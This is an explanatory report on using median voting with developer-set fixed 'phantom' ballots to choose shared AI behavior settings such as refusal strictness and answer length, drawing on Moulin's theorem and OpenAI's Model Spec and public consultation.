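# Developer defaults as fixed ballots in median votes on AI model behavior settings

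## Behavior settings, single peaks and the median vote

Developers can adjust by degrees how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, behave. A model can decline doubtful requests more or less often, and it can answer the same question in one line or in two pages. When many people have to share one setting, someone needs a rule for choosing it. Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, has a well-known rule for this, which is to ask each person for their preferred value and take the median, the middle value when the answers are put in order. Choosing a setting gets harder when the developer has already picked a value before anyone votes, as developers of AI models usually have. The theory developed from work on committees and elections, so applying it to AI settings is largely an inference.

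### What a dial is

In this report, a dial is a model behavior setting whose possible values lie in order on a line, here from 0 to 10. For refusal strictness, a model set to 0 attempts nearly everything users ask of it, and a model set to 10 declines at the slightest doubt about safety or accuracy. Verbosity runs from the shortest sufficient answer at 0 to a long essay at 10. A developer would have to tie each number to something observable, such as the share of borderline test requests that the model declines, but the median depends only on the order of the numbers.

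People want different positions on both dials. On refusals, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that an explanation made users more satisfied with a system that refused infrequently but had no significant effect on satisfaction with one that refused often. The paper also notes that in clinical, legal or security settings, a made-up answer may do far more harm than annoying a user. A hospital pharmacist and a novelist could therefore reasonably choose positions six points apart.

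The evidence on length is more detailed. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) treats verbosity as anything beyond a minimal sufficient answer, and cites earlier evidence that users often prefer short answers to simple questions. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated tastes from 115,396 votes on Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt. For a user with average tastes, an answer one standard deviation longer beat an otherwise identical one 60% of the time. Yet an estimated 9% of users preferred shorter answers, and the taste for length shifted with the prompt. The study is good evidence that users differ, but its model assumes that on a given prompt each user's liking for an answer either only rises or only falls with length, so it cannot show at what length a user would call an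 answer long enough.

### Personal settings and shared ones

Disagreement alone is no reason to vote. If one user likes terse answers and another likes long ones, and each talks to the model alone, each can choose her own setting without affecting the other. The gains from this look substantial. When Fradkin and colleagues added a description of the user's tastes to the prompt, the adjusted answers beat the same model's ordinary answers 68% of the time. They scored the answers with their estimated preferences for simulated users and collected no new human votes. A majority vote that set one answer length for all private chats would lose such gains. So a vote only makes sense where people have to share a setting, which is less common than one might think.

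The value shipped to everyone is the most obvious of them. A model has to behave somehow before its user has changed any settings, and a user who never opens the settings page keeps that behavior. No single choice suits everybody. In simulations by Fradkin and colleagues, 53% of users would have done best with a different model from the one best for the average user, even if each had to keep one model for all prompts.

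People also share a value when they share an assistant. OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT* described custom instructions that governed how ChatGPT responded in each group conversation, but the feature was a pilot, and OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* dates the start of its withdrawal to July 9, 2026. Workplaces are a more durable example. According to Anthropic's *Set organization instructions*, owners of business accounts can write instructions, including formatting requirements, that Claude follows in every conversation across the organization. GitHub's *Organization custom instructions now available* (2025) announced much the same for Copilot, its coding assistant. In an example from Anthropic's *Organization instructions in Claude for Government*, an employee who asks for a casual tone still gets formal English if the organization has asked for it, but her own instructions apply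 to anything the organization has left open.

In all of these workplace products, an owner or administrator decides without a staff vote. That may be fine for compliance rules, but it is less obviously right for matters of taste among equals. Current assistants handle such conflicts poorly without instructions for resolving them. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a research review, reports assistants that missed some users' rules or resolved conflicting preferences inconsistently. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that an assistant that takes instructions from several people needs an explicit arbitration rule, or it may favor whoever words a request most assertively. Their tests include conflicting length constraints, such as a report within 100 words and an analysis of more than 500. But they let a senior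 person's instruction override a junior's, and leave general preference aggregation to future work. A median vote is one possible method for aggregating such preferences.

The limits on personal settings are also a shared matter, because people can care about what others are allowed to choose. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* distinguishes private preferences, which concern only what a person gets herself, from "nosy" ones, which concern what other people get, such as not wanting others to see instructions for building a bomb. A user might set her own refusal strictness to 2 and still care a good deal about how low a stranger can set his. The lowest strictness anyone may select is therefore a single setting for everybody, even in a product where each user otherwise chooses freely. Leaving everything to individuals does not solve the problem. The chapter reports that Amartya Sen proved in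 1970 that if people may hold any preferences at all, including nosy ones, no rule can always give each person control over even one private choice and also respect every unanimous preference.

### Peaks and honest ballots

A user's peak is the dial value she likes best. Her preference is single-peaked if values get steadily worse for her as they move away from the peak on either side. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give the example of housemates choosing a thermostat setting. They also remark that it would be odd for a politician whose favorite income tax rate was 20% to rank 70% second and 40% third.

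The single-peak condition restricts only how a user ranks values on the same side of her peak. A user with peak 3 on refusal strictness must prefer 4 to 6, and 2 to 1. She may prefer either 2 or 5, which lie on opposite sides of her peak, and she may mind a strict model much more than a lax one. The condition rules out a valley, which is a value that she ranks below something on its left and also below something on its right. Whether real users' preferences over refusal strictness meet the condition is an empirical question. It seems a fair first guess for a quantity that runs from too little to too much, though a user who wants either a full answer or a flat refusal, and hates half-answers, would have two peaks.

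The argument also needs the idea of a strategyproof rule, under which no user can ever get a result she prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. Many familiar rules, including plurality, are not strategyproof. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, uses a case from the Roman senate, where Pliny demanded a plurality vote over three options. Suppose 102 senators rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, 101 rank them *b*, *a*, *c*, and 100 rank them *c*, *b*, *a*. If everyone votes honestly, *a* wins with 102 votes, which is the worst result for the last hundred. If those hundred vote for *b* instead, *b* wins with 201.

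Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite two years later showed that this problem is general. If voters may hold any ranking and three or more options can win, every non-random rule will in some situation reward a voter for misreporting, unless it makes one voter a dictator. Single-peaked preferences avoid this result because they exclude many of those rankings, and for the rankings that remain, some non-dictatorial rules never reward a misreport.

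The choice of rule still matters. The Roman rankings above are single-peaked along the line *a*, *b*, *c*, but the plurality vote still rewarded a lie. A median rule would order the 303 senators' favorites along that line and choose the 152nd, which is *b*. The last hundred senators would then have got *b* without lying about their favorite.

With a strategyproof rule, a user can also name her peak without guessing how others will vote. Under other rules, a voter generally needs to know how the others are voting to gain by misreporting, and Grossi notes that once some voters are expected to misreport, others have a reason to adjust their ballots in turn.

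### Nine users and one dial

Suppose nine users share one setting for refusal strictness, and their peaks are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The median is the fifth value, 4, so that becomes the setting.

There is a good democratic case for 4, because it beats every other value in a straight majority vote. Against any lower value, such as 3, five of the nine users (those with peaks at 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9) prefer 4, because the lower value lies further below their peaks. Against any higher value, such as 5 or 10, the five users with peaks at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 prefer 4. Nobody has to hold these votes, since a single number from each user is enough to find the winning value.

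The Scottish economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948. *Duncan Black* (Vlek, 2009) quotes a passage in which he looks for "that motion which can defeat every other by at least a simple majority". One of his examples of a suitable question was the legal school-leaving age. Such a motion does not always exist. If one voter ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c*, another ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, and a third ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*, then a majority prefers *a* to *b*, another prefers *b* to *c*, and a third prefers *c* to *a*. These cycles cannot occur when the number of voters is odd and all of them have single-peaked preferences. However, *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) notes that Black's conclusion does not carry over to choices that differ in more than one dimension.

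Black assumed that committee members would vote sincerely. The median also gives them reason to do so. The user with peak 9 has the most to complain about, since the result is five points below what she wants. The table shows what happens if she changes her ballot while the other eight stay the same.

| Her report | All nine ballots in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (honest) | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4 |
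| 10 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 3 |
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 3 |

She can't gain by lying about her peak. Exaggerating to 10 changes nothing, because her ballot is already on the high side and the median doesn't depend on how high it is. Any report of 4 or more leaves the dial at 4, and a report below 4 lowers it, away from her peak.

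The same reasoning applies to every user. When one user's ballot is set aside, the two middle ballots among the remaining eight mark the range in which the median can fall. For the user with peak 9, that range is 3 to 4. The median equals her report if it is within the range, and otherwise equals the nearer end. She cannot change the range because the other users' ballots fix it. An honest report gives her the best point in it, which is her peak if the range contains it and otherwise the end closest to her peak. For the user with peak 1, the range is 4 to 6, so an honest report produces a median of 4, and no other report could produce a lower one. For the user with peak 4, the range is 3 to 6, so an honest report produces a median at her peak.

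Teaming up does not help either. If the four users with peaks above 4 all agreed to report 10, the dial would stay at 4, because their ballots already lie above the median. To raise it, they would need a user with a peak at 4 or below to change her ballot, and all of those users prefer 4 to anything higher.

With an even number of users, there are two middle ballots. Elkind and colleagues show that both of those values, and any value between them, at least tie with every alternative in a majority vote, so the rule needs a way to choose one. Black left the choice to the committee's chair. Always taking the lower of the two middle ballots would also work, and no user could gain by misreporting their preference.

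So far the example has included only the nine users' votes, but in practice the developer will have shipped the model with a default setting before any of them voted. Suppose this default is 7, three points stricter than the median of the users' peaks. The developer may have chosen it because of test results the users have not seen, or only to avoid complaints. It could discard the default once the users have voted, count it as one more ballot, or write it into the rule as several fixed ballots, which stay the same whatever the users report.

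## How developers set behavior defaults and consult users

OpenAI's staff choose its models' default values, and users can change many of them. The company has also asked members of the public about its defaults, but it has kept the final decision. It currently uses several kinds of default, only some of which resemble fixed ballots.

### Who can override a default

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document about how the company wants its models to behave. It gives every instruction a level of authority, which determines who can override it. Root-level rules, such as the ban on hateful content about protected groups, have the highest authority. No message in a conversation can override them, even one from OpenAI. Only OpenAI can override system-level rules, such as the one against erotica outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts. It can vary these rules between products or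 for users of different ages.

Others, including businesses that build their own apps on OpenAI's models, can change the defaults below these levels. OpenAI calls these businesses "developers", but this report calls them "app builders" because it uses "developer" for the company that makes the model. A user-level default holds until an app builder or a user explicitly asks for something else. For example, the model should not be abusive by default, but it should roast a balding professor who asks for it. Even a hint can override a guideline, which is the lowest level. If a user opens with "yooooooooo", the model should reply casually instead of in its usual professional tone.

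The default for verbosity is a guideline, so almost anyone can change it. Refusal strictness depends partly on guidelines, such as those on how to word a refusal and on giving as much of a safe answer as possible, but many of the rules about what to refuse are at root or system level. If OpenAI ever held a vote on refusal strictness, users could choose only among the options those rules allow.

The Model Spec sets no number for either dial. On length, OpenAI says the model should take on laborious tasks and produce finished work, but should also avoid text that wastes readers' time and app builders' money. (App builders generally pay by the token, a word or piece of a word.) The right length therefore depends on the request. One sentence is enough to name the capital of France, while a question about small claims court deserves a detailed answer. A vote on default length would need something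 measurable instead, perhaps the average length of answers to a fixed set of requests. The one exact number app builders can set is a cap on the tokens the model can produce, which cuts off long answers but doesn't determine how long an answer under the cap should be.

OpenAI revises the Model Spec often. The company's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, both partly about teenage users. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) keeps the basic division between hard rules and defaults, which it describes as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference.

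Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have and which Anthropic uses in training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the new version relies less on rigid rules and more on reasoning from principles, but keeps some hard constraints, including a ban on help with bioweapons. Those constraints do not concern matters such as formatting, which the owner of a business account can already set for all staff.

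### The controls users get

OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, each of which a user can set to Less, Default or More. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates them to December 2025. OpenAI tries to keep the controls separate, so turning warmth down should make the tone more neutral without changing the answer's length or completeness.

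OpenAI also lets users choose a base style: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. These styles have no obvious order, so a group that had to share one could not take a median without first agreeing on an order. Even then, the members' preferences might not be single-peaked along it.

The table compares these controls with some of the rules in the Model Spec.

| Setting | Values | Default | Who can change it |
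|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | No fixed scale | Thorough without padding | App builders and users, even by a hint |
| Warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, headers and lists in ChatGPT | Less, Default, More | Default | Each user, for her own chats |
| Base style in ChatGPT | Seven named styles | Default | Each user, for her own chats |
| Thinking time in ChatGPT | Levels including Light, Standard and Extended | Standard | Users pick the level, and OpenAI decides how long it lasts |
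| Erotica and gore | No numerical scale | Only in suitable contexts | OpenAI |
| Hateful content about protected groups | No numerical scale | Never | Nobody, unless OpenAI rewrites the rule |

None of the ChatGPT controls loosens the safety rules, and OpenAI has committed that personalization in its own consumer products should never override anything above the guideline level. A user can therefore ask for a warmer refusal, but no setting makes the model refuse less.

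### Changes to everyone's default

OpenAI also changes defaults for all users at once. For example, it has adjusted thinking time, which is how long a reasoning model works before it answers. OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light levels on January 10, 2026, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It made another small cut to Standard on February 3 after further testing.

The January update also shortened the Extended level by mistake, and OpenAI did not restore it until February 4. For more than three weeks, people who had chosen longer thinking got less of it, although their setting still read "Extended". Similarly, if users voted for a value of 7 and the developer later changed what 7 means, the vote would lose much of its effect. A binding vote on a dial would therefore have to fix what the values mean as well as which one is used.

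Default response length has changed in the same way. In May 2026 OpenAI updated one of its main ChatGPT models to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers. In June 2025 the company had withdrawn a new version of its o4-mini model, intended to improve the length of responses, in less than a week after its monitoring tools detected an increase in content flags. Users voting on length alone could not have foreseen this increase, which is a fair argument for giving the developer some say, at least where it has evidence that the voters lack.

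OpenAI made these changes by observing users and running experiments. Its procedure for the Model Spec is more open. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and OpenAI says staff from many departments approve the final text, but users do not vote in either process.

### The case for a voting rule

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should treat disagreements about model behavior as problems of social choice. Their position paper, which grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, begins with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method. People compare a model's answers, the developer fits a second model to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model learns to score well with that second model. The method assumes that everyone's choices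 reflect one true standard. When people's standards differ, it still combines their views, but in a way that is hard to see and that nobody has defended as fair.

Writing the principles down does not avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide who writes them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people could choose the principles by vote, and cite Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI of 2023.

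The paper lists three expected benefits of social choice: a fairer system, more accurate feedback on questions of fact, and wider acceptance. More accurate feedback probably matters little for a dial such as verbosity, since most of the disagreement is about taste. Fairness and acceptance are better reasons for a vote there, though the paper argues for them without testing them.

A developer who accepts this argument still has to choose a voting rule, and that choice can decide the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank the options *A*, *B*, *C*; four *A*, *C*, *B*; nine *B*, *C*, *A*; four *C*, *A*, *B*; and two *C*, *B*, *A*. *C* wins with 25 points under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Under instant runoff, *C* is eliminated because it has the fewest first places, and *A* then beats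 *B* by 12 votes to 11. *B* wins under ranked pairs.

These rankings contain a majority cycle, which is why the three rules can give such different results. Such cycles can't occur when users have single-peaked preferences over the settings on a dial, so the median is easier to justify there than any rule is when people rank free-form answers.

The paper by Conitzer and colleagues also includes an example that suggests the median proposal. Suppose three people rate one response from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 she thinks the response deserves. The median is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0, so she gains nothing by exaggerating, like the nine users with the refusal dial. The example is about scoring one response, so using the median to set a dial is an inference, but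 a small one, because those votes are also numbers on a line.

That example includes no developer default, but two other ideas in the paper are similar to one. The paper notes that a developer might want to give some people's feedback more weight, perhaps because they have more experience. That breaks the usual democratic norm of treating all voters alike, and the paper leaves open whether the norm should apply to AI. The paper also points out that voters need not be people, since an ethical principle could act as a voter and rank a model's possible answers. A default ballot is a much simpler non-human voter, because it names the same value every time.

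### What OpenAI asked the public

The next year, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave. About a third of them lived in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). All of them could read English, but they could explain their answers in their native language.

Participants, who did not have to read the Model Spec, looked at 5 to 20 requests on which OpenAI thought reasonable people might differ. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, gave their reasons, and scored or wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI generated three of the answers to cover a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o.

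OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness, while disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure needs some caution because the reasoning model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how it read the Spec. A model that has learned what people tend to like could agree with the participants even where the Spec's text doesn't match their views.

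The researchers turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model analyzed the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher drafted the changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The automated method could handle more people, but it missed some nuances that the researcher caught. OpenAI did not take the proposals back to the participants, so it cannot be sure they would have recognized the proposals as their own.

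Staff then decided what to adopt, weighing the participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks the survey could not capture, such as mass manipulation. OpenAI accepted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. In its notes on the September 2025 Model Spec update, OpenAI credits the exercise with several improvements, including clearer language about the confidentiality of instructions from OpenAI and app builders. LLMBase, an AI news site, reports that OpenAI rejected a proposal to allow tailored political content and postponed one on erotica, although participants had supported both. That report is secondhand, but it fits the October 2025 Model Spec, in which OpenAI was still exploring how to allow erotica for adults.

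The adopted changes were to the text. OpenAI says training can lag behind the text, so the changes alone do not show that ChatGPT's behavior changed.

In this exercise, OpenAI also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements, which a median is supposed to resolve, to future research. It accepted that no single default would satisfy everyone. In its account, OpenAI describes no median vote and does not quantify the weight of the existing defaults. It raises the possibility of offering several defaults for people with different values. That would reduce the disagreement within each group, but each group would still have to settle on one default. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in public feedback of this kind.

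### Default ballots and hard limits

None of these practices is literally a default ballot, so any comparison is an inference. A default ballot has a different effect from a limit on the allowed settings. The nine users with peaks at 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 had a median of 4, and the developer's default was 7. If the developer forbids any setting below 5, the dial is set to 5, the nearest allowed value. If it instead adds two default ballots at 7, the median of the eleven ballots is 6.

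In this case the default ballots move the result further than the limit does. But if all nine users had wanted 2, the limit would still hold the dial at 5, while with the two default ballots instead, the dial would go to 2. A default ballot adds weight to the developer's preferred value, but enough users can outvote it, which is impossible with a hard limit.

OpenAI's root and system rules and the hard constraints in Claude's constitution work like hard limits. They suit cases where the developer considers some values unacceptable, no matter how many people want them.

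Users can change most of what OpenAI calls defaults for themselves, so these defaults are neither ballots in a collective vote nor limits on what a user can choose. When a user sets ChatGPT's warmth to Less, the default stops applying to her and nobody else's chats change. Such a default influences only the people who never change it, and how many people that is remains an empirical question.

OpenAI's review of the public's proposals is the closest thing to a default ballot. The existing text stayed in place unless the case for a change was strong enough. OpenAI also wrote that proposals to change rules higher in the hierarchy were less likely to succeed, which is roughly what would happen if it cast more default ballots for its more important rules. But people outside the company can't tell how many people would have to disagree with a rule before it changed, which they could work out if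 OpenAI used a published default weight.

The advantage of staff judgment over a fixed count is that staff can respond to reasons. If a new model's shorter or longer answers bring more content flags, reviewers can give that evidence a lot of weight, and they can drop a default that someone chose out of habit years ago. Default ballots count the same in both cases unless the developer changes the number of ballots before the next vote.

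## Why every truthful rule on one dial uses fixed ballots

In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin proved that on a single dial, every rule that gives users no reason to lie and meets two other fairly mild conditions is a median of the users' peaks and a set of fixed ballots. Even the plain median, which can look neutral, has fixed ballots in this sense. A developer who wants honest reports from users with single-peaked preferences therefore cannot avoid fixed ballots and has to decide where to put them.

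### Moulin's theorem

The theorem covers rules that are strategyproof for users with single-peaked preferences. The rules must also treat users alike, so swapping two users' ballots never changes the result. Finally, they must depend only on users' peaks, so two users with the same peak have the same effect even if one hates strict models and the other hates lax ones.

Arribillaga and Massó (2016), in *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability*, state the theorem as follows. With n users, a rule meets all of these conditions if and only if there are n + 1 fixed ballots x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ₊₁ on the dial such that, for any reported peaks p₁, …, pₙ,

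result = median(p₁, …, pₙ, x₁, …, xₙ₊₁).

Researchers often call the fixed ballots "phantom voters". With n users there are n + 1 fixed ballots, so the total is 2n + 1, which is always odd and leaves a single middle ballot. With nine users there are ten fixed ballots, and the result is the tenth of the nineteen in order.

For the plain median, five of the ten fixed ballots are at 0 and five are at 10, so they cancel out. With an even number of users, the fixed ballots cannot split evenly. Ten users need eleven fixed ballots, and putting six at 0 and five at 10 gives the lower of the two middle peaks. This is one of the tie-breaks mentioned earlier, so a tie-break of this kind is also a fixed ballot.

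The table shows some other ways to place the ten ballots when the nine users' peaks are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

| Ten fixed ballots | What the rule amounts to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 0, five at 10 | Plain median | 4 |
| Nine at 0, one at 10 | Lowest peak | 1 |
| Seven at 0, three at 10 | Third-lowest peak | 2 |
| One at 0, nine at 10 | Highest peak | 9 |
| Four at 0, two at 7, four at 10 | Median with two default ballots at 7 | 6 |
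| Ten at 7 | Always 7 | 7 |

The last rule is strategyproof only because nobody's report has any effect. Strategyproofness therefore does not guarantee that a rule serves users well, and most of the argument about defaults is over which of these placements is fair or useful.

### Why an honest report is best

The earlier argument for the plain median also applies to every rule of this form. Let p be a user's peak and r the result when she reports it honestly. If r equals p, she cannot gain by misreporting.

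If r is above p, any report no higher than r leaves the median at r, because her ballot has not crossed it. A report above r either leaves the median at r or moves it further from her peak. The same argument works in reverse when r is below p.

A user who misreports her peak can only leave the result unchanged or push it further from that peak. For example, with two default ballots at 7, the nine users get 6. The user with peak 4 wants a lower value, but reporting 0 leaves the result at 6 and reporting 10 raises it to 7. The user with peak 9 wants a higher value, but reporting 10 leaves the result at 6 and reporting 0 lowers it to 4.

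The proof works wherever the fixed ballots are, as long as they don't move when a user changes her report. The developer must therefore fix them before it sees any reports. It can base them on whatever it knows by then, including safety tests, old surveys or a guess about what users will want. If it computes them from the reports, a user's report may move the fixed ballots too, and the proof no longer works. The proof also fails if the developer reads the reports and then quietly decides how many fixed ballots to add. Users who suspected this would have a reason to misreport, so it would make sense for the developer to publish the fixed ballots before voting opens.

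Fixed ballots do not let groups of users manipulate the result either. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) note in *Obvious group manipulations in voting* that, when preferences are single-peaked, if no individual can manipulate a rule, no group can manipulate it to the benefit of all its members.

### Why no other rule works

The harder half of the theorem is that no other rules meet the same conditions. Moulin's proof shows that any rule that meets them has fixed ballots implicit in its formula, however complicated the formula is, and that a series of test votes would reveal those ballots.

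Suppose nine users have such a rule, and nobody knows how it works inside. First let all nine report 0, and call the result x₁. Then let one user report 10 while the other eight report 0, and call the result x₂. Because the rule treats users alike, it does not matter which user reports 10. Continue until all nine report 10, which gives x₁₀. These ten results are the fixed ballots. For the rule with two default ballots at 7, the test votes come out like this:

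| Users reporting 10 (the rest report 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The bottom row matches the fixed ballots listed for this rule above: four at 0, two at 7 and four at 10.

Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) explain in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* why these ten numbers determine the result of every other vote. Under a strategyproof rule, a user whose ballot is below the result can move her ballot to 0 without changing the result. Say she reports 2 and the result is 6. If reporting 0 lowered the result, some user with peak 2 would do better to report 0. If reporting 0 raised the result, a user with peak 0 would do better to report 2. So the result stays at 6. By the same reasoning, a user whose ballot is above the result can move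 her ballot to 10 without changing the result.

Take any vote in which the result, r, is not a value that any user reported. If everyone below r moves to 0 and everyone above r moves to 10, r stays the same. The vote is now one of the ten test votes, so r must be one of the ten fixed ballots. For example, if five users are below r and four are above, r is x₅. Ten ballots are then at or below r (the five lower reports and x₁ to x₅), and ten are at or above it (the four higher reports and x₅ to x₁₀). The result is therefore the middle one of the nineteen ballots, as the formula requires.

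Suppose some users did report r. Raising a ballot never lowers the result under a strategyproof rule, so moving all of those ballots to 0 gives a fixed ballot no higher than r, and moving them all to 10 gives one no lower than r. A similar count shows that r is again the median.

An auditor could use this to find every fixed ballot in a developer's rule for an AI dial, though no source here proposes doing so. If the auditor knew that the rule met the conditions and could run votes on a copy of it, n + 1 votes would be enough.

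The theorem holds only for rules that depend on nothing but users' peaks. Arribillaga and Massó describe a rule that chooses 10 if more users prefer 10 to 0 than prefer 0 to 10, and chooses 0 otherwise. It is strategyproof and treats users alike, but no set of fixed ballots reproduces it, because two users with peak 5 may prefer opposite ends of the dial. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proved that a strategyproof rule depends only on peaks exactly when its possible results leave no gap on the dial. The peaks-only condition therefore excludes only strategyproof rules that skip values, which seems a small loss for a dial like refusal strictness.

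A second exception arises if every user judges values purely by their distance from her peak. A rule that is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences has to allow for a user with peak 4 who prefers 0 to 7, but symmetric preferences rule out such a user because 7 is closer to 4. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, showed that further strategyproof rules then become available. These are versions of the median rules with jumps, which can help when some values are not feasible. Assuming such symmetry would be risky for refusals, because a user may mind a made-up answer much more than an unnecessary refusal.

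### When all users would agree to a change

A rule that always returns 7 will return 7 even if all nine users want 2, which most people would call a defect. A rule is efficient if it never picks a value that all users would agree to change. Requiring efficiency reduces the number of fixed ballots in the theorem from n + 1 to n − 1.

In the test votes, if all nine users report 0, an efficient rule has to return 0, so the lowest fixed ballot is at 0. If all nine report 10, it has to return 10, so the highest is at 10. These two ballots cancel out in the median, which is why eight remain. For instance, the two default ballots at 7 come with three ballots at 0 and three at 10.

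Conversely, any eight fixed ballots give an efficient rule. The result is the median of the seventeen ballots, the ninth in order. Since only eight are fixed, it cannot fall below the lowest user's peak or rise above the highest, so any change would move the dial further from some user's peak. Weymark also showed that this version does not need to assume the peaks-only condition, because efficiency and strategyproofness already imply it.

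His results hold for any set of two or more values on a line, so they also cover a setting with a few named levels. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) gives the version with n − 1 fixed ballots for an odd number of voters and a finite list of options. If nine users had to share ChatGPT's three-level warmth control, choosing an efficient rule would mean distributing eight fixed ballots among the levels, which can be done in 45 ways.

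Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2013), in *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money*, describe the designer's task this way, and their example with two options shows that fixed ballots can be ordinary. Suppose a group of n voters is choosing between the status quo and a reform, and places m of its n − 1 fixed ballots on the reform and the rest on the status quo. The reform then passes if at least n − m voters support it. With nine voters, four fixed ballots on each side produce simple majority rule. With three on the reform and five on the status quo, the reform needs six real votes, a two-thirds majority. Many clubs and legislatures require such majorities to change their basic rules, and few people would consider that vote rigging.

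Gershkov and colleagues also point out that, in their model, no efficient and strategyproof rule can take account of how strongly people feel. A hospital pharmacist for whom a lax model is dangerous gets the same single ballot as someone with a mild taste for caution. If the rule gave more weight to users who said they cared more, users would have a reason to say so whether or not it was true. Designers can still allow for strong feelings when placing the fixed ballots, if they can estimate those feelings before the vote.

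### Floors and ceilings

Developers may not always want efficiency. The hard limits in the previous section override even a unanimous vote, and developers can write these limits as fixed ballots too. If all n + 1 fixed ballots are at 3 or above, the result cannot be below 3, because at most n of the 2n + 1 ballots can be lower. In general, the lowest fixed ballot is a floor on the result and the highest is a ceiling, and Weymark showed that every value between them is possible.

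Suppose the developer wants a refusal strictness of at least 3 and otherwise wants the plain median. It moves the five fixed ballots at 0 up to 3 and leaves the other five at 10. With the nine users' original peaks, the lowest ten ballots are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, so the result is still 4.

If the users with peaks 3 and 4 both come to prefer 2, the plain median falls to 2. With the floor, the lowest ten ballots are now 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the dial stops at 3. Honest reporting is still best, because the users who want 2 cannot move the dial below 3 by reporting 0, and those who want more than 3 gain nothing by exaggerating.

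The developer can also move only some of the five ballots up to 3, which sets a floor that a large enough majority of users can override. With all five at 0, it takes five users with peaks below 3 to bring the dial below 3. Each ballot moved up to 3 raises that number by one. With four moved, all nine users need peaks below 3, and with all five moved, even all nine can't bring the dial below 3. The only difference between a strict limit and a mild preference for the status quo is therefore how many ballots the developer moves.

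The full floor makes the rule inefficient. If all nine users want 2, they still get 3. The inefficiency matters less if the limit exists to protect other people, because efficiency as defined here counts only the users who vote, and people the model's answer might harm usually can't vote.

Users could also vote on a setting's limits, each reporting the range of values she finds acceptable. *The Limits of Tolerance* (Miller, 2025) studies such votes mainly for legal standards such as defamation, but it also mentions a developer who wants to know whether a language model's answers fall within the range that people accept. Miller proved that a strategyproof rule that treats voters alike must combine the lower ends and the upper ends separately, with fixed ballots for each. If three people accept 1 to 6, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5, taking the median of each end gives a range of 2 to 5. A separate majority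 vote on each value would approve 2 to 3 and 4 to 5 but reject the values in between, which makes little sense as a limit.

A developer has less freedom to place fixed ballots when the vote is about a range. According to *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026), taking the plain median of each end is the only rule that is strategyproof, is efficient and treats voters equally, and it does so only when the number of voters is odd. In a vote on a range, a developer would therefore have to choose between default ballots and efficiency, though it could have both in a vote on a single value.

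### Users who count differently

So far every user has had equal influence. That may be the wrong assumption in a workplace, since the business is responsible for what its assistant does. The theory also covers rules that give some users more influence than others.

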